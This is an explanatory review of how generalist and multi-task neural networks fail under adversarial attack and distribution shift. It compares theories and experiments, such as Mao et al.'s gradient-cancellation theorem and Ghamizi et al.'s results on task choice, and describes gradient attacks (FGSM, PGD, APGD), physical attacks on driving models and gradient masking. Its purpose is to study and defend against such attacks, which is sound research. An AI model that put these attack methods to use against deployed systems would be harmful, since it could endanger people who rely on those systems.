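# Safety and failure modes of single networks trained across many tasks and modalities

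## What a generalist network is and how its failures are measured

A generalist network is a single neural network that does many tasks with one set of weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the network processes an input. The tasks often span several modalities, or kinds of data, such as text, images, audio and robot actions. A specialist model does one task or handles one modality. For example, a network that only estimates how far away each point in a photograph lies is a specialist, but it would be a generalist if it also captioned the photograph and answered questions about it.

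A generalist network uses the same weights for all its tasks, which is a stronger condition than using the same architecture. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, point out that researchers commonly use one architecture for many games or control problems but train a separate set of weights for each. A fault in one set then affects only that task, whereas a fault in a generalist's shared weights might affect every task, and so might a repair. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, give the usual reasons for sharing weights: a shared model needs fewer resources to run and tends to generalise better.

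"Failure" here covers both accidental mistakes and mistakes that an attacker provokes. Many fields distinguish safety, which is protection against accidents, from security, which is protection against malice. *SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a review of 229 works on multimodal models, argues that the two are hard to separate within a model because attackers exploit the same weaknesses that cause accidents. It therefore counts a successful attack on the model as a safety failure.

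### Two designs

In one common design, a shared encoder feeds several task heads. The encoder turns an image into features, a long list of numbers that summarise its contents. Each task head uses those features to produce one kind of output, such as a depth map or a label for every pixel (segmentation). *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) writes the loss on task c, which measures how wrong the output is, as ℓ(D_c(F(x)), y_c), where F is the encoder, D_c is the head for that task, x is the input and y_c is the right answer. Training reduces a weighted sum of these losses, so every task influences the encoder, but each head is trained only by the loss on its own task.

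The other design does away with heads and turns everything into one long sequence. Gato, the system that Reed and colleagues built at DeepMind, is the standard historical example. With the same weights it plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. Its designers first convert each kind of data into tokens, the small units that a language model reads:

- Text becomes word fragments, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
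- Images become patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
- Button presses become integers below 1,024.
- Continuous quantities, such as the torque at a robot's joint, fall into one of 1,024 bins, which take the numbers from 32,000 upward.

A transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) with about 1.2 billion parameters then learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. The training loss covers only text and actions, so Gato takes images as input but never produces them.

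Gato's architecture does not specify which task it is doing, and two tasks can use the same format of observations and actions, so the network needs a prompt to identify the task. During training, a quarter of the sequences begin with part of another episode of the same task. In use, a demonstration serves as the prompt. With separate heads, the engineer selects the task by choosing which output to read, whereas a sequence model's task is set through its input, which an attacker can alter.

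Reed and colleagues trained Gato on 604 tasks, made up of 596 control tasks and eight datasets of text or of images with text. Gato scored more than half of what an expert scores on more than 450 of the 604. The count of 604 is a generous measure of breadth, because 254 of the tasks come from DM Lab, a suite of simulated 3D environments, and another 79 come from Atari games.

*AR-Omni* (2026) presents a model with one joint vocabulary for text, speech and images, in which a single transformer predicts the next token, whatever its type. *From Models to Systems* (2026), a survey of multimodal learning, explains that such models take in sound through a codec, which converts the waveform into discrete tokens that are interleaved with the text tokens. The model in *MODUS* (2026), from EPFL, Apple and other institutions, predicts any modality from any other without modality-specific heads. Its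 outputs include depth and surface orientation, which would each have a separate head in the encoder-and-heads design.

Not every "unified" model shares this much. Unified multimodal models both understand and generate several modalities, and *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts them into three groups. Some predict tokens for every modality. Others use one transformer for text and images but generate the image by diffusion, a process that removes noise step by step. In the rest, a vision-language model passes its internal features to a separate image generator. Sharing varies even among token predictors. According to *Accelerating Unified Multimodal Models with Core-Expansion Routing and Unified Computation Scheduling* (2026), Chameleon and Emu3 couple understanding and generation tightly, while Janus uses a separate visual encoder for each. UniAR,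 the system in *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026), predicts image tokens in its shared backbone but uses a separate decoder to turn them into an image. Any claim that shared weights spread or prevent failures therefore has to specify which weights the tasks share.

### Attacks and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the term formally for a classifier. Given an image x that the network classifies correctly, another image z is adversarial if the network puts it in a different class and the distance between x and z is at most ε. The largest change the attacker may make, ε, is called the perturbation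 budget.

Distance between images is commonly defined in two ways. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A colour picture 256 pixels on a side has 196,608 values between 0 and 1. Moving every one of them by 8/255, a common budget and about 3% of the brightness range, is a change of 8/255 in ℓ∞ but about 13.9 in ℓ2. An ℓ2 budget of 8/255 is therefore far stricter than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so a value of ε means little unless the norm is stated.

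Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple arithmetic to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. Each input changes by only ε, but the change in the sum grows with n, which is large for images.

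How well an attack works depends heavily on the attacker's access to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the loss responds to a small change in each input value. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and must query the model or build the attack on a substitute. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples so that it resists them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, their network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and over 64% against black-box attacks.

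Experiments on generalist networks repeatedly use three gradient attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then shifts all pixels by the full budget in a single step. It was designed for speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, and it seldom finds the worst image within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the directions after each one. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves it to the nearest image inside. Auto-PGD (APGD) also adjusts the step size. It starts with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

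A weak attack makes a network look safe, so resistance to FGSM alone is poor evidence of robustness. APGD was only slightly stronger than a well-tuned PGD. Across the models that Croce and Hein attacked, average robust accuracy (the share of test images for which the attack finds no adversarial example) was 54.84% under PGD and 54.00% under APGD, both with the standard loss. But researchers often tune attacks badly. When Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two other attacks and ran the set on more than 50 classifiers that had been presented as robust, all but two had lower robust accuracy than originally reported, 13 of them by more than 10%. Such results are why researchers call for adaptive attacks, which the tester adjusts to the particular model or defence.

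With several tasks, the attacker also has to choose a target. A single-task attack raises the loss on one task and ignores the others, while an all-task attack raises the combined loss. Mao and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where misreading the colour of a traffic light may cause a crash even if every other prediction is right. An attacker who wants to fool the whole system must instead cause errors in object recognition and depth estimation at the same time. The single-task attack is more dangerous for any given task because the attacker doesn't have to raise the loss on the others, so a network that withstands all-task attacks may still be easy to fool on a single important task.

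All-task attacks are also harder to build well, which complicates the measurements. Zhang and colleagues found that when they added the tasks' losses together, segmentation dominated, and the attack behaved much like one on segmentation alone. They corrected for this by scaling each task's gradient by its current loss.

A depth map can't be scored as simply right or wrong, so *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2021) measures the proportion by which a task's error grows under attack. This allows comparison across tasks, but a model with a smaller error on clean images shows a larger proportional rise for the same absolute increase in error. Theoretical work instead uses adversarial vulnerability, which is the average rise in loss under the worst permitted change to the input.

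### Failure without an attacker

Networks also fail without being attacked. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. For example, a network that learned to read road signs from summer photographs may misread them in winter, when snow covers half of each sign.

Reed and colleagues ran a small test of how well Gato stacks unfamiliar shapes with a robot arm. When the training data included the test shapes, Gato stacked the blocks in 75.6% of attempts, compared with 74.6% for a single-task baseline. On shapes absent from training, Gato succeeded in 50.2% of attempts and the baseline in 49%. The drop is about the same for both, although the two Gato figures come from different versions of the network. Later work on distribution shift often uses effective robustness, which measures how far a model's accuracy on shifted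 data exceeds what its score on ordinary data would predict.

### Three meanings of transfer

People say that failures "transfer" in generalist networks, and they mean at least three different things.

- **One input, several tasks.** An attacker alters an image to spoil segmentation, and the depth estimate from the same network goes wrong as well. This need not happen: Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on segmentation or depth alone had limited effect on the prediction of surface orientation.
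- **One attack, several models.** An altered image that fools one network also fools another with different weights. Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial examples on an ordinary digit classifier and showed them to an adversarially trained one, which erred on 19.6% of them. In the opposite direction the error rate was 40.9%.
- **Training on one task, behaviour on another.** Here nobody alters an input. The weights themselves change, as when Gato's pretraining on unrelated data helped it learn some new tasks and hindered others.

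Each of these failures needs its own evidence. An image that fools two separately trained networks is not evidence about the effects of sharing weights, because those networks share none. A network could also learn new tasks without losing any old skill, yet still get every output wrong when given a single altered image.

### Why a fair comparison is hard

Testing whether breadth itself makes a network safer or more fragile would require two networks that differ only in the number of tasks they are trained on. Researchers can come close with the encoder-and-heads design. The Taskonomy dataset of indoor scenes has labels for many tasks on the same photographs, so adding a task adds labels and a head but no photographs, and the encoder stays the same size. Ghamizi and colleagues trained networks on 935 combinations of tasks this way and compared multi-task networks with single-task networks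 of the same architecture. Mao and colleagues gave their single-task baselines the same input dimensions as the multi-task networks because input size itself affects robustness.

Large sequence models offer no such control, because each new task usually brings its own data and developers tend to enlarge the network to hold it. Size alone can change the result. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. Reed and colleagues' closest equivalent to a matched pair tested skill rather than safety. They trained a specialist with Gato's architecture and size on only 51 Atari games, and it beat the average human at 44 of them, compared with 23 for Gato. Gato may have scored lower because other tasks competed for its capacity, or because those games made up too little of its training mix (under a tenth), and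 the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Chat models also differ from specialists such as depth estimators because developers train them to refuse harmful requests. If a chat model that accepts images resists an attack better than a specialist does, the cause could be its size, data or safety training rather than the number of tasks it was trained on. The cleanest comparisons therefore come from small vision networks, but applying their results to the large sequence models that people now use requires further argument.

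Researchers have developed three rival views, mostly by studying those small networks. Mao and colleagues hold that training on more tasks makes a network harder to attack, even when the attacker targets only one of them. Ghamizi and colleagues reply that having more tasks does not guarantee robustness, which depends on which tasks the network learns together. Zhang and colleagues argue that the more parameters tasks share, the more easily an attack on one task spreads to the others.

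## The view that training on more tasks protects a network

Mao and colleagues argue that deep networks are easy to fool partly because they learn too few tasks. They support their claim about attacks on all tasks at once with a theorem and experiments, but they have only experiments for their claim about attacks on a single task.

### How the gradients cancel

The theorem starts from an estimate in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018), which showed that a small attack with budget ε can raise the loss by about ε times the size of the loss's input gradient. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value. The attacker does this by aligning the change with the gradient, whereas the effects of random noise would mostly cancel.

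The gradient's size is its Euclidean length for an ℓ2 budget and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for an ℓ∞ budget. Mao and colleagues use ℓ2. The estimate is exact only for vanishingly small changes, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that other terms could dominate for larger ones. In their experiments, though, average gradient size closely tracked measured vulnerability.

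Now give the network M tasks with equal weight, so that its total loss is the average of the M task losses. Write r₁ for the input gradient of the first task's loss, r₂ for the second, and so on. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the joint gradient is

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / M.

Two arrows of length 1 that point the same way have an average of length 1. If they stand at right angles, the average has length 0.71, and if they point in opposite directions it vanishes. The theorem applies this to M arrows in a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixel values. The squared length of R is

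‖R‖² = (1/M²) × (the sum of all ‖rᵢ‖² + twice the sum of rᵢ·rⱼ over all pairs of tasks).

Mao and colleagues then average over images and make two assumptions. Each task's gradient averages to zero across the data, and all the gradients have the same average squared length, σ². The zero average turns each product rᵢ·rⱼ into a covariance, which measures how far two gradients tend to point the same way. If the tasks' gradients are uncorrelated, every covariance is zero and only the M squared lengths remain:

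average ‖R‖² = Mσ² / M² = σ² / M.

Taking the square root gives σ/√M. An attack on four uncorrelated tasks therefore raises the average loss half as much as an attack on one, and an attack on 100 raises it a tenth as much. Because σ/√M is the root-mean-square length of R, which is never smaller than the average length, the derivation gives an upper bound on vulnerability.

### How much related tasks gain

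Most vision tasks are related, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge, and their theorem allows for this. It keeps the covariances and makes vulnerability proportional to

√( (1 + (2/M) × the sum over all pairs of Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)/σ²) / M ).

If every pair of tasks has the same correlation, ρ, the sum over the M(M−1)/2 pairs is ρM(M−1)/2, and the formula simplifies to √((1 + (M−1)ρ)/M). The table gives its value for several numbers of tasks, where a single task has the value 1.

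| Tasks attacked (M) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The same expression equals √(ρ + (1−ρ)/M). Adding tasks shrinks only the second term, so vulnerability never falls below √ρ, however many tasks the network has. With ρ = 0.5, four tasks already achieve about 70% of the maximum possible reduction. Mao and colleagues remark that no adversarial example could fool every task of a network with infinitely many uncorrelated tasks, which corresponds to the ρ = 0 column. Any positive correlation shared by all the tasks keeps vulnerability above zero.

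One of their experiments shows this levelling off. They treat each pixel of a segmentation as a separate task, since the network has to label each one. In a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of photographs of urban driving scenes, they measured the gradient for random subsets of the output pixels. The gradient shrank as the subset grew, and it shrank fastest when the subset was small. A few random pixels tend to be far apart and largely unrelated, whereas a large subset contains many neighbours. Mao and colleagues offer the smaller gradient as the reason earlier researchers had found segmentation harder to attack than classification.

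### What happened with real tasks

Mao and colleagues then trained networks with a shared encoder and a separate head for each task. On Taskonomy, the set of indoor scenes, they began with segmentation and added five tasks one at a time. The joint gradient generally shrank with each addition, though depth estimation was an exception. Under all-task attacks, segmentation scored up to 7 points higher than in the single-task network, and errors on other tasks were up to 60% lower.

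The segmentation scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU), on a scale from 0 to 100. For each class of object, this metric divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover, then averages the results over the classes. On Cityscapes, the gains from all-task training were much smaller. When the network also learned depth and image reconstruction (reproducing its own input), its segmentation score under an all-task attack rose from 15.75 to 16.36, and its depth error fell from 6.81 to 5.81.

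For single-task attacks, they gave the main task full weight in training and the added, or auxiliary, tasks a small one, then attacked the main task alone. The budget was 4/255 in ℓ∞. These are the Cityscapes results for segmentation, in mIoU:

| Tasks in training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation only | 48.58 | 26.35 | 13.04 | 10.15 |
| With depth | 48.61 | 26.28 | 13.64 | 10.51 |
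| With reconstruction | 49.61 | 26.79 | 14.76 | 11.22 |
| With both | 48.19 | 26.71 | 14.48 | 11.52 |

The 100-step attack lowered the specialist's score of 48.58 by more than 38 points, and training on extra tasks recovered between 0.4 and 1.4 points. None of these networks would be reliable enough for use in a car if attacked. For depth, the same attack raised the specialist's error from 1.80 to 10.8. Training with segmentation reduced it to 9.69, still more than five times the error on clean images.

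The gains are small but, reassuringly, they persist under stronger attacks. Networks that appear robust only because their gradients mislead the attacker tend to lose their advantage as attacks get stronger. The network trained on all three tasks led by 0.36 points under FGSM, 1.44 after 10 steps of PGD and 1.37 after 100.

The broadest evidence comes from Taskonomy. Mao and colleagues took 11 tasks and paired each, as the main task, with each of the other 10, which gave 110 two-task networks. They attacked only the main task, with 50 steps of PGD at the same budget. By their count, 90 of the 110 networks resisted better than the single-task baseline, with a mean relative gain of 10.23% over all 110. On clean images 70 of them did better, by 4.7% on average. (Their table shows 88 gains, plus two losses of less than 0.2% that they apparently treated as ties.)

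Some of the individual gains are large. The segmentation score for indoor scenes fell from 43.19 to 13.36 under attack when the network had learned only segmentation, but only from 46.30 to 19.32 when it had also learned depth. Adding segmentation also helped depth, reducing the error under attack from 0.115 to 0.047, with a clean error of about 0.03 in both cases. Segmentation, two-dimensional edges, two-dimensional keypoints and surface curvature each improved with all ten partner tasks.

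Other tasks gained little. Image reconstruction did worse with seven of its ten partners and lost 0.87% on average. The two depth tasks, which differ in how they measure distance, account for about two-fifths of the total gain, and without them the mean falls to about 7.4%. The printed errors for one of these depth tasks are, oddly, lower under attack than on clean images. A misprinted unit would explain this without affecting the relative gains, but the absolute values for that task are unusable as printed.

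For each pair, Mao and colleagues tried two weights for the auxiliary task, 0.1 and 0.01, and kept the one that gave higher robust accuracy. This calls for more caution, because each two-task result is the better of two runs. If auxiliary tasks did nothing and scores varied only by chance, the better of two runs would still beat a single baseline run two times in three, or in about 73 networks out of 110. The actual count of 90 is well above that. But the ten networks with the same main task share one baseline, so an unusually poor baseline could produce ten apparent gains at once. The result is still good evidence that auxiliary tasks often help, though the true effect is probably smaller than 10%.

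### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the average loss when the attacker targets every task, so it can't show that any single task is safer. For example, if four tasks have uncorrelated gradients of length 1, an attacker who targets all four raises each task's loss, and therefore the average, by 0.5ε. An attacker who targets one task raises its loss by the full ε, as if the other three did not exist. The average then rises by only 0.25ε, half as much as in the first attack, even though the targeted task has suffered the most damage possible.

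The derivation also doesn't use the shared encoder. Four separate specialists given the same photograph also have four input gradients, which cancel in the same way. The theorem therefore compares an attack on many outputs with an attack on few, not a generalist with a set of specialists. Sharing an encoder might even weaken the protection, because all the tasks' gradients then pass through the same layers back to the image, which could make them more alike and raise ρ.

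There is some indirect evidence for this. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked separate networks for detecting and for outlining objects in road scenes. An attack on one detector cut the mean average precision (higher is better) of an outlining network with the same encoder design from 19.8 to 1.5, and that of an outlining network with a different encoder design from 21.0 to 9.4. Chen and colleagues conclude that giving each task a different encoder may be more robust than using one for all. However, even the networks with the same encoder design had separate weights, so the experiment bears on how similar the gradients are and does not directly test sharing an encoder.

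The theorem assumes that the average gradient with respect to the input is zero, but this does not follow from Mao and colleagues' justification, which is that the network has converged, meaning that training has finished. Convergence implies only that the loss no longer changes much, on average, with small changes to the weights. If the tasks' gradients have a common average μ, that average remains however many tasks the attacker targets. For otherwise uncorrelated tasks, the average squared length of R is ‖μ‖² plus a remainder that shrinks as M grows, so the root-mean-square length of R cannot fall below ‖μ‖.

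Mao and colleagues also assume that the gradients are identically distributed, but their own results give a reason to doubt this. When they added depth estimation, the joint gradient did not shrink as predicted. They attribute this to the unlimited range of depth values, which permits larger losses and therefore larger gradients. If a task whose gradient has length 1 is combined with an uncorrelated task whose gradient has length 3, the joint gradient has length √(1 + 9)/2, or about 1.58, so the pair is more vulnerable than the original task was alone. With two uncorrelated tasks, this happens whenever the new gradient is more than √3, or about 1.7, times as long as the old one. Ghamizi and colleagues, who suspected that the theorem's assumptions are too restrictive to hold in practice, also link the effect of an added task to the size of its gradient.

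Tasks can differ in how sensitive they are to altered inputs, even when they share an output format. The *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a competition to attack driving models that take in camera images and answer questions in text. It reports that sensitivity varied with the type of question. It also reports that having six camera views did not by itself make the models robust, because coordinated changes could affect the features shared across cameras.

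A smaller problem is that the proof covers ℓ2 attacks, whereas Mao and colleagues ran their experiments with ℓ∞ attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, the relevant quantity is the sum of the absolute values in the joint gradient. Uncorrelated gradient values at the same pixel still partly cancel when averaged across tasks, so a similar 1/√M ceiling should hold under the same assumptions.

All-task attacks are hard to build well, so a network that survives one may appear more robust than it is. *UniAda* (2026) presents an attack on driving models with several outputs, and raises the possibility that attacking the outputs together works better on each one than attacking it alone. The first-order theory rules this out for small changes, because following a task's own gradient raises its loss fastest. It could happen only with larger changes, or if the single-task attack gets stuck and the other tasks' gradients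 move it forward.

### Why an extra task might protect a single one

If cancellation doesn't explain the gains under single-task attacks, training on the extra task must change the encoder so that the main task's own gradient becomes smaller or harder to exploit. *GAT* (2023), which develops a training method based on auxiliary tasks, gives the usual argument for why this could happen. A network that learns one task may learn accidental patterns in that task's data. Different tasks have different noise, so features that serve two tasks are less likely to depend on accidental patterns in either task's data. The second task also acts somewhat like additional training data.

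Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that continuing to train a network after its training loss had reached its minimum could improve its accuracy on new images but severely damaged its robustness to attacks, because the last few points of accuracy required much larger gradients. Regularisation, which is any pressure on a network to find a simpler solution, reduced this vulnerability. An auxiliary task could protect the main one by exerting the same kind of pressure.

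Daras, Gkalitsiou and colleagues (2022), in *Multitasking Models are Robust to Structural Failure*, worked out how such pressure arises in a linear network. In their example, the input is three numbers, and each of three tasks depends on a different one. The network must compress the input into a single number before answering. With two tasks, its best option for each is to respond with strength 0.5 to both relevant inputs. With three tasks, it responds with strength 1/3 to all three, so the length of the response vector falls from 0.71 to 0.58.

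Daras and colleagues used the result to study damaged weights. They proved that adding independent tasks makes a linear network more resistant to heavy random noise in its weights, but that adding strongly overlapping tasks does not. They also compared versions of GPT-2, a small language model, trained on English alone and on English and Greek. The English-only model performed slightly better when intact, but the bilingual one overtook it once they had deleted enough weights.

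Random damage to weights is a different threat from an altered image. In the linear example, however, the response vector is also the input gradient of the network's answer, so a shorter vector means that a small change to the input changes the answer less. The network also becomes less accurate, because it now responds to inputs that are irrelevant to the task. Large networks have far more room for their features and may not lose accuracy in this way, but they are not guaranteed to become less sensitive to input changes either.

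The clearest support for a training effect comes from a study of a network that performs only one task when attacked. In *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020) used unlabelled video to train a segmentation network to estimate depth as well, but used the depth task only during training. On Cityscapes, this network consistently outperformed one trained on segmentation alone, under both noise and adversarial attacks. Because there was no second output to attack, cancellation between tasks can't explain the difference. *Composite Learning for Robust and Effective Dense Predictions* (2022) describes earlier work with a similar result for classification, where the added task was to recognise how far an image had been rotated.

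### Support from newer models

Newer work on driving found much larger differences between generalists and specialists. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) adapted vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, to recognise traffic signs, keep a car in its lane and detect vehicles. They compared these models with specialist networks trained on the same data. The physical attacks they tested were shadows on signs, dirty-looking patches on the road and camouflage on vehicles. The specialists lost between 33% and 74% of their performance, while the vision-language models lost less than 8% on average. On shadowed traffic signs, one specialist dropped from 96% accuracy to 23%, while the best vision-language model stayed near 98%.

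The vision-language models were much larger and had learned from far more data, and the attacks had been designed to fool specialist systems. These facts weaken what at first looks like the most impressive evidence for the view. A fair test would need to account for size and data, and to use adaptive attacks built against the vision-language models.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues did include a comparison that comes closer to isolating the number of tasks. They trained a separate vision-language model for each of the three driving tasks and a single model for all three. The single model needed less memory than the separate ones combined and was about as robust, so combining the tasks didn't add protection. All these models had already learned a wide range of material before the driving tasks, so two more narrow tasks may have made little difference.

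Having several tasks can also protect a system by letting their outputs back up or check one another, which requires neither cancellation nor better features. Mao and colleagues point out that if an attacker spoils one output, the car may still be able to rely on another. Chen and colleagues used this idea to detect attacks. They compared the objects found by a detection network with those found by an outlining network, and flagged an image if the two disagreed too often about what was where. In all 30 pairs of networks they tried, an attacked image had at least an 85% chance of looking less consistent than a clean one, and in most pairs the chance exceeded 95%.

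Those attacks targeted one network at a time. An attacker who knew about the alarm would try to make both outputs wrong in the same way, for instance by making the same pedestrian disappear from each. The difficulty again depends on how closely the gradients of the two tasks align.

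## The view that the choice of tasks matters, not their number

Ghamizi and colleagues tested whether the protection that Mao and colleagues reported holds more widely. They concluded that protection depends on how easy each task is to attack rather than on the number of tasks, and that adding a weak task can make the whole network more vulnerable.

Ghamizi and colleagues used the same 11 Taskonomy tasks to train 935 networks, each with a main task and one or more auxiliary tasks. By default, the shared encoder was ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and all tasks had equal weight in training. The standard attack was PGD with 25 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, twice the budget Mao and colleagues had used on their 110 two-task networks. Ghamizi and colleagues then varied the norm, the budget (from 4/255 to 32/255), the encoder and the length of training.

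### How much the extra tasks helped

Ghamizi and colleagues scored each network by its relative task vulnerability, which they defined as

v = the average over images of (error under attack − clean error) / clean error.

A value of 5.61 means that the attack multiplies the error by 6.61 on average. For segmentation, the error is 1 minus the overlap between predicted and true regions.

Under ℓ2 attacks, the networks with more tasks were less vulnerable, as Mao and colleagues had claimed. The benefit became unreliable under ℓ∞ attacks and at attack budgets above 4/255, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them. Multi-task networks with larger encoders did worse, and when the attacker targeted one task, 80% of those built on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 were more vulnerable than single-task networks with the same encoder.

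The results for ResNet-18 are more mixed. This table gives relative vulnerability (lower is better) for five of the tasks when PGD targets only the main task. Z-depth and Euclidean depth are the two depth tasks, and "edges" are the outlines where one object hides another.

| Main task | Alone | With segmentation | With z-depth | With Euclidean depth | With surface normals | With edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
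| Segmentation | 0.82 | – | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Z-depth | 5.61 | 5.74 | – | 5.28 | 6.88 | 6.41 |
| Euclidean depth | 6.40 | 5.93 | 6.14 | – | 7.12 | 8.31 |
| Surface normals | 10.82 | 7.43 | 9.48 | 8.93 | – | 9.08 |
| Edges | 22.57 | 12.93 | 19.29 | 18.44 | 15.16 | – |

Under ℓ∞ attacks, 11 of the 20 task pairs tested by Ghamizi and colleagues were less vulnerable than the specialist network with the same main task. Every partner task reduced vulnerability for surface normals and edges, while segmentation was the only task that every partner made more vulnerable. These results contradict the paper's statement that no specialist was more vulnerable than the multi-task networks with the same main task. They support its more cautious claim that adding a task doesn't guarantee protection.

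When PGD targeted both tasks, 16 of the 20 pairs were less vulnerable than the specialist, and the four exceptions were again the segmentation pairs. This is fairly close to what Mao and colleagues found for all-task attacks. The lower vulnerability may partly reflect an attack that concentrated on segmentation. When paired with segmentation, z-depth had a vulnerability of 1.99 under the joint attack, compared with 5.74 when the attacker targeted depth alone.

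### Marginal vulnerability

Ghamizi and colleagues introduced marginal adversarial vulnerability to explain why adding some tasks helps and adding others hurts. If V(N) is a network's adversarial vulnerability, measured on the joint loss, when an attacker targets N of its tasks, then the marginal vulnerability of one more task is V(N+1) − V(N). A positive value means the joint loss rises further when the attacker also targets that task.

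They then proved an upper bound for small attacks. With equal weights,

V(N+1) − V(N) ≤ ε × (average ‖r_new‖ + the largest average ‖rᵢ‖ among the existing tasks),

where r_new is the input gradient of the new task's loss and the rᵢ are those of the tasks already under attack. The number of tasks doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Ghamizi and colleagues take this to mean that the change depends on how robust the new task is and how weak the weakest existing task is, whatever the number of tasks.

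The bound can't establish that, because it only caps the rise in vulnerability, and the cap is never negative, so vulnerability could rise, stay the same or fall. For two tasks with uncorrelated gradients of length 1, the bound allows vulnerability to rise by up to 2ε when the attacker adds the second task. It actually falls by about 0.29ε, because the length of the joint gradient shrinks from 1 to 0.71 (the cancellation behind the 1/√M theorem).

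A tighter limit follows from elementary geometry. With equal weights, the new joint gradient is N/(N+1) times the old one plus 1/(N+1) times the new task's gradient, and the length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths. To first order, therefore,

V(N+1) − V(N) ≤ (ε × average ‖r_new‖ − V(N)) / (N+1).

This version partly supports Ghamizi and colleagues. A new task can raise the joint vulnerability only if its own gradient is longer, on average, than the existing joint gradient, so adding a robust task can't raise it. But the number of tasks matters too. If the existing joint gradient has length 1 and the new task's has length 3, adding the task can raise vulnerability by up to ε if there was one task before, but by at most 0.2ε if there were nine.

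The claim that adding tasks does harm is based on measurements. Ghamizi and colleagues trained a network on five tasks and extended an attack to one task after another. The network's vulnerability often rose as they added tasks to the attack. In two of the four sequences they plot, most of the rise came when they added segmentation, which they name as the main cause across all four.

This experiment has two limitations. First, the network had learned all five tasks from the start, so only the list of targets changed. The result shows what happens when an attacker adds a target, but an engineer deciding whether to train on another task needs to know how that training would change the network. Second, the joint loss adds quantities on different scales. Segmentation used cross-entropy, which grows without limit as the network becomes confident in a wrong label, while the other tasks used the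 average absolute error. Segmentation may dominate the sum simply because its loss takes larger values.

In the table above, adding segmentation to training reduced the vulnerability of surface normals and edges more than adding any other task did, and it also helped Euclidean depth. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, adding segmentation improved results under attack for all ten other tasks. The advice to add "less vulnerable" tasks is hard to apply because segmentation is the most vulnerable task by joint loss but the least vulnerable by relative error.

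### A false gain from task weights

If some tasks dominate the joint loss, an obvious remedy is to give them less weight. Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the two-task networks with weights that Taskonomy's creators had worked out for each combination of tasks. Under PGD the improvement looked large, and all 20 pairs became less vulnerable than both their equal-weight versions and the specialists. Ghamizi and colleagues then tested the same pairs against APGD, an adaptive attack.

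| Main task and partner | PGD, equal weights | PGD, tuned weights | APGD, equal weights | APGD, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation with z-depth | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Z-depth with segmentation | 5.74 | 1.25 | 17.17 | 18.27 |
| Euclidean depth with segmentation | 5.93 | 2.16 | 15.50 | 20.72 |
| Surface normals with segmentation | 7.43 | 6.61 | 12.99 | 12.35 |
| Edges with segmentation | 12.93 | 6.44 | 135.4 | 125.8 |

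The benefit disappeared under APGD. Across all 20 pairs, the tuned weights lowered vulnerability in 11, raised it in eight and left it unchanged in one, which is what chance would produce. A second adaptive attack, which rebalances the tasks' gradients at every step, also removed the benefit.

Ghamizi and colleagues attribute the false gain to gradient masking. Each step of PGD follows the local slope of the loss, which works only if that slope points toward large errors. Training can leave the loss almost flat around ordinary images, or full of small bumps, so that the slope becomes a poor guide. PGD then stalls and the measured error stays low, even though a much more damaging image exists within the budget. Here each step moved a pixel value by 2/255 within a band 16/255 wide, so the attack may have kept stepping over the worst values. APGD shrinks its steps as it runs, which helps it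 avoid this problem.

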